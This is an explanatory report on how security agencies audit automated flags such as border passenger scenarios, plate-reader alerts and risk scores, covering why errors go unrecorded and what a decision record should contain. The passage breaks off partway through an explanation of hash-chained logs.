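# Auditing and human review of automated decisions in security agencies when errors go unrecorded

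## How automated flags work in security agencies

Border, police, intelligence and military agencies use software to flag people, vehicles and messages for closer attention. A flag can be a simple match between a number plate and a list of stolen cars, or a score from a statistical model that is hard to interpret. An officer is supposed to examine the flag, which is not a finding of guilt, and decide whether to act. The officer may later learn whether the software picked out the right person. In an audit, someone other than the operator uses records to check what the software did and whether it was right, which is difficult when the agency keeps no usable record of the flags that turned out wrong.

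The scale of the practice in the United States is partly public because federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which covers border and immigration enforcement, classed 35 law-enforcement uses as "high impact" for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The White House budget office applies that label when an AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

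### One flag from start to finish

*Canada Border Services Agency* (2017), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes the whole process of screening air passengers for national-security risks. Airlines must first send the border agency each traveller's name, birth date, gender, nationality and passport details before arrival, along with reservation data that may include itinerary, baggage, seat and payment. About 29 million people a year arrive by air. A record made at this point would show what the airline sent and when, which matters if a flag later turns out to rest on a mistyped birth date.

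Software then compares each traveller with "scenarios", which are sets of conditions on characteristics such as age, gender, the origin of the travel document, and the length and pattern of travel. The agency ran 188 national-security scenarios during the year that the regulator examined. It had earlier given each passenger a numerical risk score, which required somebody to choose the threshold for raising a flag, but scenarios have no such number. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, a later report by Canada's national-security review body, explains that a traveller has to meet every condition in a scenario. How easily a traveller is flagged therefore depends on how broadly somebody wrote the rule. The record of each flag should show which scenario raised it, which version was in use, and what data it used.

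About 60,000 travellers a year matched, or 0.2 percent. Each match went to an officer at the agency's targeting centre. The system automatically queried US border authorities, and the officer could also search Canadian police and intelligence databases, tax records and social media. Officers cleared nearly everyone at this stage. For 552 people, they issued a "target", a notice to colleagues at the airport to refer the traveller for further examination. A record could show what the officer looked at and why that was enough to clear or refer the person.

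The airport examination is the action, and the examining officer's report is the closest thing to an outcome. But more than 99 of every 100 flags were for people whom officers then judged to be low risk, and the border agency told the regulator that it kept no active record of them. No scenario flagged the rest of the 29 million travellers for examination, so a dangerous person among them would be discovered only in some other way, such as through a random check or a crime.

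### Kinds of flagging system

One kind of system applies rules to passenger data. The other kinds differ mainly in what the software compares, and therefore in where errors enter.

Watchlist matching compares a name and a few identifying details with a list that officials compiled. US federal agencies use the terrorist watchlist and subsets of it to inform screening and vetting, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. A flag can be wrong because the software matched the wrong person, or because the right person should never have been on the list. Someone has to report what happened to show which error occurred, and police do not reliably do so. The Washington Times (2026) reported that GAO asked 21 police officials about encounters with listed people, and more than half said their officers do not always call the FBI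 when they should.

Number-plate readers share both weaknesses. In Los Angeles, cameras in patrol cars photograph passing plates, software turns the image into characters, and an alert appears on the car's computer when the plate matches a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210,568,103 reads and the in-car system produced some 50,180 alerts on 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles. In another 161 cases, they confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but found that the vehicle was not stolen. The inspector general cites late updates as one cause, because a plate can stay on a hot list after police have recovered the car.

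The records don't support the error rate of about one third that comparing 161 with 337 would suggest. For 4,575 alerts, the stored outcome is "no action taken", which the software also enters when an officer selects nothing. About one patrol car in ten carries roof-mounted cameras, and the alert system for those cameras stores no outcomes.

Unlike a license plate, which either equals an entry on a list or doesn't, two faces can only be more or less similar, so a face-recognition match depends on how much similarity someone decided was enough. US immigration officers (ICE) use a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify, which the border agency operates. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* relays a case, documented by the news site 404 Media, in which the app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. The case contradicts ICE's earlier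 claim that the app's results were a "definitive" determination of immigration status, though a single case can't establish an error rate.

Risk scores predict behaviour rather than establish identity. *Hurricane Score*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory, describes a model that ICE has used since February 2019 on people it supervises outside detention. An officer or analyst enters the case details, and the model returns a number from 1 to 5 for the risk that the person will abscond. ICE trained the model on inactive cases, and its variables include sex and age. Officers may consider the score among other factors when they tighten or loosen supervision, and DHS acknowledges that an inaccurate score might lead to stricter requirements. Such predictions are hard to check because if a person with a score of 5 gets closer supervision and does not abscond, the score may have been wrong or the supervision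 may have worked.

ICE has used a language model to sort tips from the public since May 2025. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* lists two outputs, a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and a recommended case category from a fixed list. Analysts can then get to tips in urgent categories faster. The model may recommend a routine category for an urgent tip or leave a crucial detail out of a summary, and these errors are harder to count than a wrong match. DHS does not classify the tool as high-impact. It has treated some other tools as having no impact on rights because a human reviews their output. Just Security disputes this reasoning because the information may still be used in an investigation or prosecution.

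The FBI has also described the reverse order, in which language models go over tips that a person has already reviewed. The bureau received about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, according to The Washington Times (2024), and one of its officials said the models were used this way because they can spot what people miss. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* reports that the bureau also gives every tip a "lead value" that brings the most threatening calls to its examiners' attention. In that case, the examiner has to catch the model's mistakes.

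### The arithmetic of rare targets

A few terms describe how such systems go wrong:

- A **false positive** is a flag on someone or something that lacks the property the agency is looking for.
- A **false negative** is a case that has the property and gets no flag.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of all true cases that the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of everyone else that it leaves alone.
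- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct.
- The **base rate** is the share of the whole screened population that has the property.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the software, and people tend to misjudge the base rate's effect. Suppose 10 million travellers pass through a system, 100 of them are of concern, and sensitivity and specificity are both 99 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
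|---|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not of concern | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

The system finds 99 of the 100 people it should find. It also flags 1 percent of 9,999,900 harmless travellers, which is 99,999 people. Precision is 99 divided by 100,098, or about 0.1 percent: roughly one correct flag in a thousand. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

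With the same software and a base rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, precision would be 50 percent.

epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by a group that campaigns against passenger-data retention, sets a similar example beside early figures from Austria. By mid-May 2019 the Austrian passenger-data office had received 7,633,867 records. It was getting about 490 hits a day and had confirmed 51 matches in all. Depending on whether the count starts in February or March, that makes something like 37,000 to 50,000 hits, of which between 0.10 and 0.14 percent held up. The closeness to the invented example is partly luck, and a confirmed match need not be a dangerous person, but the order of magnitude is telling.

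The group goes too far, though, in saying that better accuracy cannot cure the problem. If the system in the table wrongly flagged one harmless traveller in 100,000 instead of one in 100, about half of its flags would be right. A second check would also help. If officers reviewed all 100,098 flags with the same 99 percent accuracy, and their mistakes were independent of the software's, about 98 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would remain, raising precision to about 9 percent. That gain depends on the officers' independence, so an officer who leans on the computer's answer, a habit called automation bias, adds much less.

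### Auditability and its neighbours

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish between transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability, which people often confuse. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means that a human can understand how the system arrives at an output. Auditability is the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, and it depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Accountability goes further and requires somebody to answer for the system's use and outcomes, and to put right what went wrong.

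An agency can disclose that it uses automated tools without giving readers enough information to check them. The US Justice Department's public inventory shows that the FBI's AI uses rose from 19 to 50 in a year, including several that suggest facial matches. But FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) found that the inventory gives no detail on how the FBI manages the risks of its new face-matching tools, and that all but one of the bureau's high-impact uses run on products from unnamed vendors.

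The public is not allowed to see Canada's passenger scenarios, but the privacy regulator could review a sample of 90 target files. It found that officers had used social-media material without documenting any attempt to verify it. The regulator could audit only the cases of travellers whom officers had referred for examination.

Plate-reader alerts in Los Angeles are easy to explain but hard to audit. An alert appears because the plate was on the list, but the inspector general could not determine the overall outcomes even with the raw alert data. The city also shows that an audit can achieve little by itself. California's state auditor recommended in 2020 that the police department write data safeguards into its plate-reader contracts, and in July 2026 the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General was still asking for enforceable safeguards.

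### Why security differs from welfare or credit

Welfare offices and lenders also score people, and they make plenty of mistakes. But a refused claimant or borrower knows about the refusal and can contest it. A lender also eventually learns whether the people it approved repay, and defaults are common enough to count.

Security agencies work with much less feedback. Their targets are rare, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false flags and few true cases to learn from. Agencies also keep their criteria secret, often for good reason, since a smuggler who knew them could plan a trip to avoid being flagged. They keep some totals secret too. GAO left the number of US persons on the terrorist watchlist out of its public report because agencies considered it sensitive.

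Some people never learn that an automated system flagged them. In one year, more than 59,000 Canadian travellers whom officers cleared before landing had their details sent to US authorities. They were not examined at the airport, so nothing there told them that they had matched a scenario. Other flags are obvious to the person affected. Los Angeles officers used high-risk tactics, which generally means drawn weapons and shouted commands, in 46 of the 68 alert-driven stops that ended in arrest. A driver whom police stop that way over an outdated list entry will know that something went wrong.

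## What counts as an error and why it goes unrecorded

A driver whom police stop at gunpoint after a plate-reader alert may know that something went wrong but not what. The camera may have misread the plate, the hot list may have been out of date, or the alert may have been right and the officers had no need to draw their guns. An agency has to distinguish these cases to count its errors, because they have different remedies and some look like successes in the statistics.

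### Five kinds of error

Every flag implies that a particular person, vehicle or message has some property that the agency cares about. People use the word "error" for at least five things that can go wrong with it:

- Wrong identity: the system or the officer has mistaken one person for another, as when ICE's face-recognition app misidentified the same woman twice.
- Wrong inference about the right person: the identity is correct, but the person lacks the property. The 161 Los Angeles vehicles that were on a hot list but not stolen belong here.
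- A flag that is correct by luck: the person has the property, but the reasons for the flag had no real connection with it.
- A breach of procedure: the agency used data, a criterion or a power that its rules do not allow. The flag itself may be right or wrong.
- A correct flag followed by a disproportionate act: officers find what they were looking for and then do more than the finding warrants, such as strip-searching a traveller over an undeclared bottle of whisky.

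Only wrong identities and wrong inferences are false positives. An agency that counts only false positives will treat breaches, overreactions and flags that were right by luck as successes. It will also overlook false negatives.

### Hard cases

Suppose a scenario flags a traveller as a possible terrorist, and the officer at the airport finds undeclared goods in her suitcase. The examination produced a result, but the inference behind the flag was still wrong. According to NSIRA, Canada's targeting centre calls a result "direct" if it concerns the issue that prompted the target and "indirect" if it concerns a different one. An agency that counts both as successes can make a useless scenario look effective. If one air traveller in ten carried undeclared goods (an invented figure), a terrorism scenario that picked people at random would "succeed" a tenth of the time.

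Flags are also harder to prove wrong when their stated purpose is broader. In at least 20 scenarios, NSIRA found that officials had cited three or more grounds for refusing entry, such as security, serious crime and organised crime, without explaining why all of them were relevant. Evidence on any one of those grounds would be enough to justify the flag.

An examination that finds nothing does not prove that the flag was wrong, because someone planning an attack may carry nothing suspicious. But if the agency treats every such case as unresolved, it can never count a flag as wrong. It therefore has to decide beforehand what would count against a flag and how long it will wait for evidence.

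A single case cannot show whether a result was due to luck. The supporting documents for one of the Canadian scenarios included speculative claims from an op-ed. If that scenario led officers to a smuggler, the catch would not show whether the claims were right. Only a longer series of results, compared with what officers find among other travellers, could show that.

A flag can be accurate and still breach the rules. Canadian regulations limit the use of airline reservation data to identifying people who may have committed terrorism or a serious transnational crime, which must carry a prison term of at least four years. The border agency's policy applies this limit to the whole targeting programme. Failing to present the right visa or travel documents carries at most two years, so a scenario that looked only for that offence could break the rule even if every flag were correct. In at least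 28 scenarios, NSIRA could not tell from the paperwork why the offence met the four-year requirement.

### The Canadian review of air passenger targeting

NSIRA's review, published in November 2023, covers the programme as the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) ran it between November 2020 and September 2021. It was a legal review rather than an accuracy test. NSIRA asked whether the agency used passenger data within its legal limits, and whether it could justify treating travellers differently by age, sex or national origin. The second question raised the issue of accuracy, because different treatment is hard to justify if the indicators behind it don't predict anything.

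The agency selects passengers in two ways. The first is automatic and uses scenarios. In the second, called "flight list targeting", an officer picks a flight that seems risky and then picks passengers from its list, relying on experience and reading. Either way, an officer then assesses the passenger and may issue a target.

NSIRA read the templates of all the scenarios active on 26 May 2021, then studied the supporting documents and performance data for 12 of them. NSIRA chose nine of the 12 for variety, and the agency chose the other three. The 12 are therefore not a random sample, and the results may not hold for the other scenarios. The reviewers also examined 83 targets from January to March 2021, 59 selected manually and 24 by scenarios, and watched a live demonstration.

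For each of the 12 scenarios, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was credible and recent, whether it explained the choice of indicators, and whether it came from enough cases. No established thresholds existed, so they set their own. They treated information more than five years old as out of date, samples of fewer than 10 as too small, and samples of more than 300 as representative. A scenario did not have to meet every criterion.

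Eleven of the 12 still lacked an adequate justification. For nine, the agency could not find all the documents it had cited as support. Four relied on information more than five years old. In 11, the documents did not show whether the indicators reflected a pattern among many passengers or only a handful of past cases. In at least four, nothing connected the indicators to a confirmed offence.

Missing paperwork doesn't prove that a scenario fails to work, but the performance data weren't reassuring either. In many scenarios, fewer than 5 percent of matched passengers led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence. The best scenario, which was also the only one with adequate documentation, reached 16 percent. About a quarter of all targets, manual and automated, led to a result the agency counts as a success, and the rate ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 percent among the sampled scenarios. Three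 of the 12 produced nothing in the two years of data, either because no passengers matched them or because officers issued no targets.

The 5 percent and the quarter are compatible because they have different denominators. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 passengers match a scenario, officers issue targets for 160 of them, and 40 examinations produce a result, which is 25 percent of targets but 4 percent of matches. If half of those results were indirect, the scenario's intended issue was found in only 20 people, or 2 percent of matches. NSIRA did find that many of the scenarios led to results on issues other than the one they were designed to detect.

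Even good figures of this kind would have had no baseline for comparison. The agency did not track the results of examinations that followed random referrals, or travellers it had not targeted but later caught by other means. It therefore could not tell whether targeting worked better than picking passengers at random.

The review also found that the agency documented manual selection worse than automated selection, so an audit of the software alone would have missed the worse records. Each scenario has a template that names the suspected offence and the legal provision. For manual selection, a policy required officers to record their activities in notebooks, but the procedures did not specify which stages to document or what to record. NSIRA could confirm that every scenario served a purpose that customs law allows, but it could not confirm this for the manual choices because it could see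 the officers' reasons only indirectly, through the targets they issued. In 2019–20, only 15 percent of the people officers picked for a full assessment became targets. Even among the 59 manual targets in the sample, NSIRA could clearly identify a terrorism offence or serious transnational crime in only 29.

The government accepted all five of the review's recommendations. In its response, which NSIRA has published, it said it was satisfied that a justification for the targeting existed but conceded that the documentation could be better. It promised to update the rules for scenarios to include the justification for each indicator, and to continue its annual reviews, but it gave no dates. The promise of more annual reviews is weak, since scenarios were already reviewed regularly when NSIRA found the outdated evidence. NSIRA had also asked for data on a baseline comparison group, and in reply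 the government promised better data on how decisions affect different groups but did not mention a baseline.

A second review, NSIRA's *Canada Border Services Agency Enforcement Flags*, may show whether the agency's records have improved. NSIRA submitted it on 15 April 2026 and had not published it by the end of that month.

### How errors disappear

Errors can go unrecorded simply because there is nowhere to record them. In Los Angeles, for example, a "no action taken" entry could mean that the alert was false or that officers were busy. Canada had a similar gap with "lookouts", notices about known high-risk people who may try to enter the country. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the Auditor General told a parliamentary committee that the border agency did not record examination results for everyone it intercepted because of a lookout.

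Sometimes the outcome is recorded, but in a different database from the flag. CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens* (2023), an internal study of how border checks affect different groups, explains that one system stores examinations and another stores seizures and other enforcement actions. Nothing reliably links the two systems, and one examination can generate several enforcement records. As a result, travellers of one nationality, which the agency did not disclose, had a calculated success rate of more than 100 percent.

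Where the agency did match targets with results, it could compare success rates across departure countries. Between 2015 and 2020, about 6 percent of the contraband targets that came from scenarios produced a result. The departure country with the most of these targets had a rate of 3 percent, while another had a rate of 52 percent but accounted for only 5 percent of the targets. The evaluators suggested that the targeting centre reconsider where it focuses.

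Cleared flags leave less of a record. The privacy regulator learned that the Canadian agency kept no active record of them, and NSIRA adds that the agency deletes information after five years. Deletion protects innocent travellers, but the agency can delete a name and still keep a count. Its rules already let it use passenger data with the identities masked for two years to test scenarios.

Nobody checks most of the people whom the system never flags, so false negatives are usually discovered by accident. Lookouts are an exception, because the agency knows whom it is waiting for and can tell when that person gets through. The Auditor General found that officers had missed 15 percent of lookouts, but the agency did not monitor information about all of the misses.

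A generous definition of success can also hide errors. CBSA calls a successful examination "resultant", but it defines the word in two ways. In its evaluation, an examination is resultant if officers find an offence and take a step such as seizing goods or imposing a penalty. NSIRA points out that the targeting centre's own definition doesn't require a confirmed offence. A reader who sees that a quarter of targets were "resultant" therefore can't tell how many of those travellers had broken a law.

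Errors of conduct go unrecorded unless somebody reports them. In a 2020 survey for the same evaluation, 227 of 922 frontline staff said they had seen a colleague discriminate against a traveller in the previous two years. Of those witnesses, 36 said they reported it and 94 said they did not. Some feared reprisals, and some thought colleagues could defend their actions by pointing to the many risk indicators they are allowed to use. Only a fifth of frontline staff answered the survey, so these proportions may not hold for the whole workforce. The question also covered officers' behaviour in general, not specifically their response to automated flags.

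Finally, an agency can ensure that no flag counts as an error by treating flags only as leads, which contain no claim that could be wrong. The Canadian definition of a target makes this easy. An officer issues a target when the assessment has not ruled out a risk, and a target does not mean that the traveller has done anything wrong. If the airport examination then finds nothing, the target was still technically correct, because the officer had been unable to rule out the risk.

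This view has some merit for a single flag. *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025) reports that the border agency now uses a tool at six land crossings that gives each person entering Canada a "compliance score". The agency plans to use it at all land borders, according to CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (2025). A poor score followed by a clean search does not show that the score was wrong, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain. But if it rains on only ten of a hundred days with that forecast, the forecasts are bad. Leads can be wrong as a group in the same way, and the agency can find out only if it keeps the result of each case. Leads can also burden travellers. A secondary examination takes between 8 minutes and 2.5 hours, may include a search of the traveller's phone, and can end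 with the agency sharing the results with other countries.

### The argument from few recorded errors

An agency with few errors on file may conclude that its system is accurate. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. When the system makes an error, somebody notices.
2. Whoever notices makes a record.
3. The record survives in a form that people can find and count as an error.
4. The number of recorded errors is small compared with the number of decisions that could have gone wrong.

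An error stays on record only if somebody notices it, somebody records it and the record survives. Nobody notices when the system fails to flag a traveller it should have flagged, unless the traveller is caught in some other way. Flags that are right only by luck also go unnoticed, because they look like successes. Errors that are noticed go unrecorded where the software has no field for the outcome or staff prefer to keep quiet. Even a recorded error may not survive, because records are deleted, databases are not linked and "resultant" has a broad meaning.

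These losses multiply:

recorded errors = actual errors × share noticed × share of those recorded × share of those kept and countable.

As a hypothetical example, if staff notice one error in ten and record a fifth of those, and half of the records survive in usable form, then one error in a hundred leaves a usable record. Ten usable records would mean about 1,000 errors. An agency without outcome records can't replace these invented shares with real ones.

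A small error rate can be accurate and still mislead, depending on the denominator. Canada's scenarios flagged only 0.2 percent of air travellers in the year the privacy regulator examined. Even if every flag had been wrong, the agency could have said that it had not wrongly flagged 99.8 percent of travellers.

A short file is evidence of accuracy only if an inaccurate system would have produced a longer one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

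P(few recorded errors | accurate system) ÷ P(few recorded errors | inaccurate system).

Where nobody can record an error, both probabilities equal 1, and so does the ratio. The short file is then no evidence at all.

Critics cannot conclude from NSIRA's figure of under 5 percent that more than 95 percent of matches were wrong. Officers cleared most of the matched passengers without an airport examination, and some of those passengers may have been carrying what the scenario was designed to detect. The precision of the scenarios is therefore unknown, and it could be better or worse than the figures suggest.

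### When a grave threat justifies a low hit rate

Agencies can reply that a low hit rate is acceptable when the threat is rare and grave. NSIRA accepts this principle, noting that some threats are unlikely but would do great harm, and that a scenario with no results is not necessarily a bad one. Simple arithmetic supports the reasoning. Let *p* be the share of flagged travellers who pose the threat, *H* the harm prevented by catching one of them, and *C* the cost of one examination. Examining flagged travellers is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If preventing an attack is worth 100,000 examinations, then the examinations are worthwhile even if only one flagged traveller in 50,000 poses the threat.

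But this justifies examining people and is little help in deciding whom to examine. Officers who picked travellers at random would also find occasional true cases, at some rate *q*, and each would be worth just as much. The scenario's advantage over random selection is (*p* − *q*) × *H* per examination. If *p* is no greater than *q*, the scenario adds nothing, however serious the threat.

The reply therefore depends on records that the Canadian agency mostly lacked. To estimate *p*, the agency has to separate direct results from indirect ones, since finding undeclared goods doesn't show that a terrorism scenario works. To estimate *q*, it needs the results of random examinations, which the Auditor General called an important baseline in 2007. The cost *C* includes the traveller's time and the sharing of personal data as well as the officer's wages. For *H*, the agency needs a written estimate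 of how likely the threat is and how much damage it would do, which 11 of the 12 scenarios lacked.

Random checks work much better for common offences than for rare threats. If one traveller in 100,000 poses a threat, 10,000 random examinations will probably find nobody, and the agency will need other evidence, such as tests with known answers or well-documented past cases. The *Canada Border Services Agency's 2024 to 2025 Departmental results report* (2025) sets a goal that searches of travellers' goods should produce results at least ten times as often when officers choose whom to search as when the choice is random. To measure that, the agency has to record what random searches find.

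Another goal in the same report is that at least 16 percent of air travellers targeted for examination should yield the "intended result". This is stricter than counting anything an officer happens to find, but the figure combines all kinds of threat, so the agency could meet it through drug and immigration cases even if its terrorism scenarios found nobody.

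## What a record of a flag must contain

If a terrorism scenario leads officers to undeclared whisky, anyone counting successes a year later needs to know which scenario raised the flag and what it was meant to find. That information may well exist, but in separate records that different people keep for different purposes.

### Logs, decision records and programme documentation

In a system log, software records what it does and when, for example that a camera read a certain plate at 14:02 and an alert appeared. The Los Angeles inspector general had raw data on some 50,000 alerts but still couldn't determine how they had turned out.

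Programme documentation covers the whole system's purpose, legal basis and tests, and the evidence behind its indicators. Canada's scenario templates are an example. A reviewer can use them to judge whether the agency had good grounds to look for a pattern, but not whether an officer had good grounds to stop a particular traveller.

A reviewer needs a **decision record**, the stored account of one flag, from its inputs and the system version to the human decision and the outcome. New York police logs lacked much of this information for some face searches. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports a city watchdog's finding that the logs listed 98 approved requests over two years to search image collections outside the department. The logs contained little explanation of why anyone had approved them, so an auditor can't judge the requests,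 only count them.

### Reviewability

Decision records alone won't reveal every cause of a wrong flag. If an official set a threshold on poor evidence two years ago, each flag since then will look correct by the system's own standards. This is a good reason to keep systematic records at every stage of commissioning, development, operation and investigation, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommend in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). For a passenger-screening system, this would mean keeping the agency's original specification, the data and tests the developers used, what the system inferred about each traveller, and what the agency later learned about the effects and lawfulness of its decisions.

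They also point out that the parties involved answer to different audiences. A developer may have to satisfy the agency, while the agency has to satisfy a regulator, a court or the traveller. Each audience needs different information, so a single huge archive would serve none of them well.

The framework is a method for deciding what to keep, but it doesn't specify a format. An agency could follow it and still have to combine records from five databases to understand one flag. Canadian evaluators had roughly this problem when they tried to match examinations with seizures.

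### Record sufficiency

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a standard for the record of a single decision that gives something a status open to dispute, such as "accepted" or "suspicious". A record is sufficient if it is true and if somebody with nothing else to go on, apart from the material it refers to, can account for the status, judge how far to trust it, work through the decision again, and challenge it. If nobody can repeat a decision because it rested on judgement, the record must make that clear.

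From these four uses, Brandes derives ten questions that the reader must be able to answer:

1. What did somebody assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What has to remain true for it to hold?
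9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it?

A record should answer each question because at least one of the four uses fails without that answer. If the seventh is unanswered, for example, a later officer may read "flagged for drugs" as "known smuggler".

Brandes separates four properties that are easy to confuse. *Conformance* means that the record has the right structure and its parts agree, which software can check. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which can only be checked against evidence from outside the record. *Merits* refers to whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

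The tests show that conformance guarantees little. Brandes removed as much from the records as the original format allowed, and they still passed its validation without a claim, rule or reasons. Brandes added three further checks. Two rejected such blank records, but all three accepted a deliberately false record that reported a split vote as unanimous. They also accepted a truthful record of a misapplied rule, but a reader could find that mistake because the record contained both the rule and the date that contradicted it.

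Real records had similar problems. Brandes examined 25 entries from an EU database in which online platforms explain why they restricted content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and one had the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. A language model graded the entries and Brandes checked its grades, so an independent reader might count somewhat differently.

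These results come from invented records and a small sample of content moderation. Nobody has tested whether people with a sufficient record challenge or repeat decisions better than people with an ordinary one. None of the ten questions covers what happened next, which matters for flags. A record of a stop could answer all ten and still omit the result of the search, so an agency that wants to count its errors has to add the outcome.

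### Evidentiary adequacy

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a narrower criterion, which concerns yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether a human could have intervened. To support such a finding, a record must assign the events to the relevant legal categories, which Janssen calls typing, and contain the relation between the events that makes the finding true or false.

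Suppose a log contains the entries "09:13, status 2" and "09:40, search". Nobody can tell from these entries, or from more like them, whether a human reviewed the flag before the search. The log must identify "status 2" as an officer's decision and link that decision to this search. To show that the officer could have stopped the search, it would also have to record that the officer had the authority and enough time to do so.

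The criterion is close to a truism, since a record can't establish a fact without the information that fact depends on. It is still useful for an agency that has kept millions of log entries, perhaps to meet a legal logging duty, and assumes that an auditor can use them to answer any question. Janssen claims only that typing and relation are necessary; a record can have both and still be incomplete or false. The criterion also leaves out statistical properties such as fairness, so it does not cover error rates. Estimating an error rate requires many records and knowledge of how they were selected.

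Janssen has planned an experiment in which three groups of experts would judge the same cases. The first group would use a plain log, the second a log with relations, and the third a log with relations and legal categories. If the first group answered questions about relations as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The 2026 paper reports no results.

### One complete record

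Suppose a border agency scores arriving passengers from 0 to 100 for the risk of drug smuggling, and it flags a woman who lands on 3 March. Her record is invented for this example.

| Field | Entry | Error that could not be found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Drug smuggling; customs search power | An unrelated find that the agency counts as a success, or a search for a purpose the law forbids |
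| Input data and source | Ticket booked one day before departure; airline file received 2 March, 18:40 | A wrong fact that came from somebody else |
| System version | Model 4.2, in use since 10 February | A fault that arrived with an update |
| Threshold | 80, approved by the head of targeting | A cut-off that is badly placed, or that somebody changed without permission |
| Score | 83 | Scores that don't rise with the real risk |
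| Reviewer's view before seeing the flag | "No examination", 09:12 | Poor judgement by the officer, as distinct from the software |
| Reviewer's view after seeing it | "Examine", 09:13 | A sound judgement that the officer gave up because of the flag |
| Reasons | "Late booking, short stay", written at 09:13 | A flag that was right by luck, or a reason that somebody invented after the search |
| Time spent | Three minutes before the flag, 40 seconds after | A review too quick for anyone to have read the file |
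| Action | Two bags searched in 55 minutes; phone not searched; details sent to one foreign agency | A search that went further than the suspicion warranted |
| Outcome | No drugs; undeclared cheese | A false positive |
| Limits and challenge | Not a finding of smuggling; lapses on 3 April; complaints to the oversight body | An old suspicion that a later officer treats as a fact |
| Later correction | 20 March: she had booked five weeks ahead, and the airline rebooked her after a cancellation; corrected score 61; foreign agency informed | Other wrong flags with the same cause |

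An auditor with only a log would see a score of 83 and perhaps a search that found no drugs, which looks like bad luck. The full record lets an analyst rerun version 4.2 with the correct booking date and get a score of 61, well below the threshold. The analyst can then look for other passengers whom airlines rebooked after cancellations, since the same mistake probably raised their scores too.

The outcome field should distinguish drugs from anything else officers find, and "not checked" from "nothing found". It should also have no default, or it will fill up with entries like the "no action taken" in Los Angeles. The officer should write the reasons for a search before carrying it out, because it is easy to think of good reasons once drugs have been found. Brandes notes that US courts apply a similar rule to federal agencies, judging a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

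The reviewer's initial judgment, made before learning the software's result, is the hardest item to obtain. If officers receive only flagged files, they know that the software has flagged everyone in the queue, even if the screen hides the score. The agency therefore has to mix in some unflagged files, at least for a share of the reviews. Software can easily measure the time spent on a review, but this is weak evidence of how carefully the officer examined the file, since it may stay open while the officer is away.

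Software can fill in most of the fields, which would limit the extra work that officers may object to. About 60,000 passengers matched a Canadian scenario in a year, and one more minute of writing for each would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. Reviewing extra unflagged files would add to that.

### Cleared flags and people whom nobody flagged

An agency that wants to save effort or protect privacy may keep records only of the flags that led to action. Suppose its system flags 1,000 people. Officers clear 900 after reviewing their files and search the other 100, finding drugs on 20. Judging by the stored cases, one flag in five was right. But nobody searched the 900, so the share of correct flags could in principle be anywhere from 2 percent, if none of them were smugglers, to 92 percent, if all of them were.

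Searching a random sample of the people whom officers would otherwise clear could narrow that range. Reviewers also need the files of cleared cases to see why officers dismissed the flags. If officers dismiss nearly every flag based on late booking, the agency should probably examine that indicator. Biometric Update reported that police records in New York contained no denied requests for outside face searches. Either nobody refused a request in two years or nobody recorded the refusals, and an auditor would draw quite different conclusions in each case.

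The agency also needs a sample of unflagged cases, both for the baseline that Canada's border agency lacked and to see how many more people it would flag if it lowered the threshold from 80 to 70. If police arrest a smuggler who entered unflagged last month, the agency can also learn from the smuggler's stored score. A score of 78 would suggest that the threshold was the problem, while a score of 12 would suggest a problem with the model or its data. A small random sample will rarely include that smuggler, so to learn from such misses the agency would have to keep everybody's scores for a while, or keep the inputs and the old software to recalculate the score.

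### How a hash chain protects a log

Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some respondents described falsified records. In one reported case, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A hash chain makes this kind of tampering visible.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash. Changing one letter gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same hash. The chain works as follows:

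1. The software writes the first entry, *e*₁, and calculates its hash: *h*₁ = H(*e*₁).
2. When it writes the second entry, it joins the previous hash to the new text and hashes the two together: *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂).
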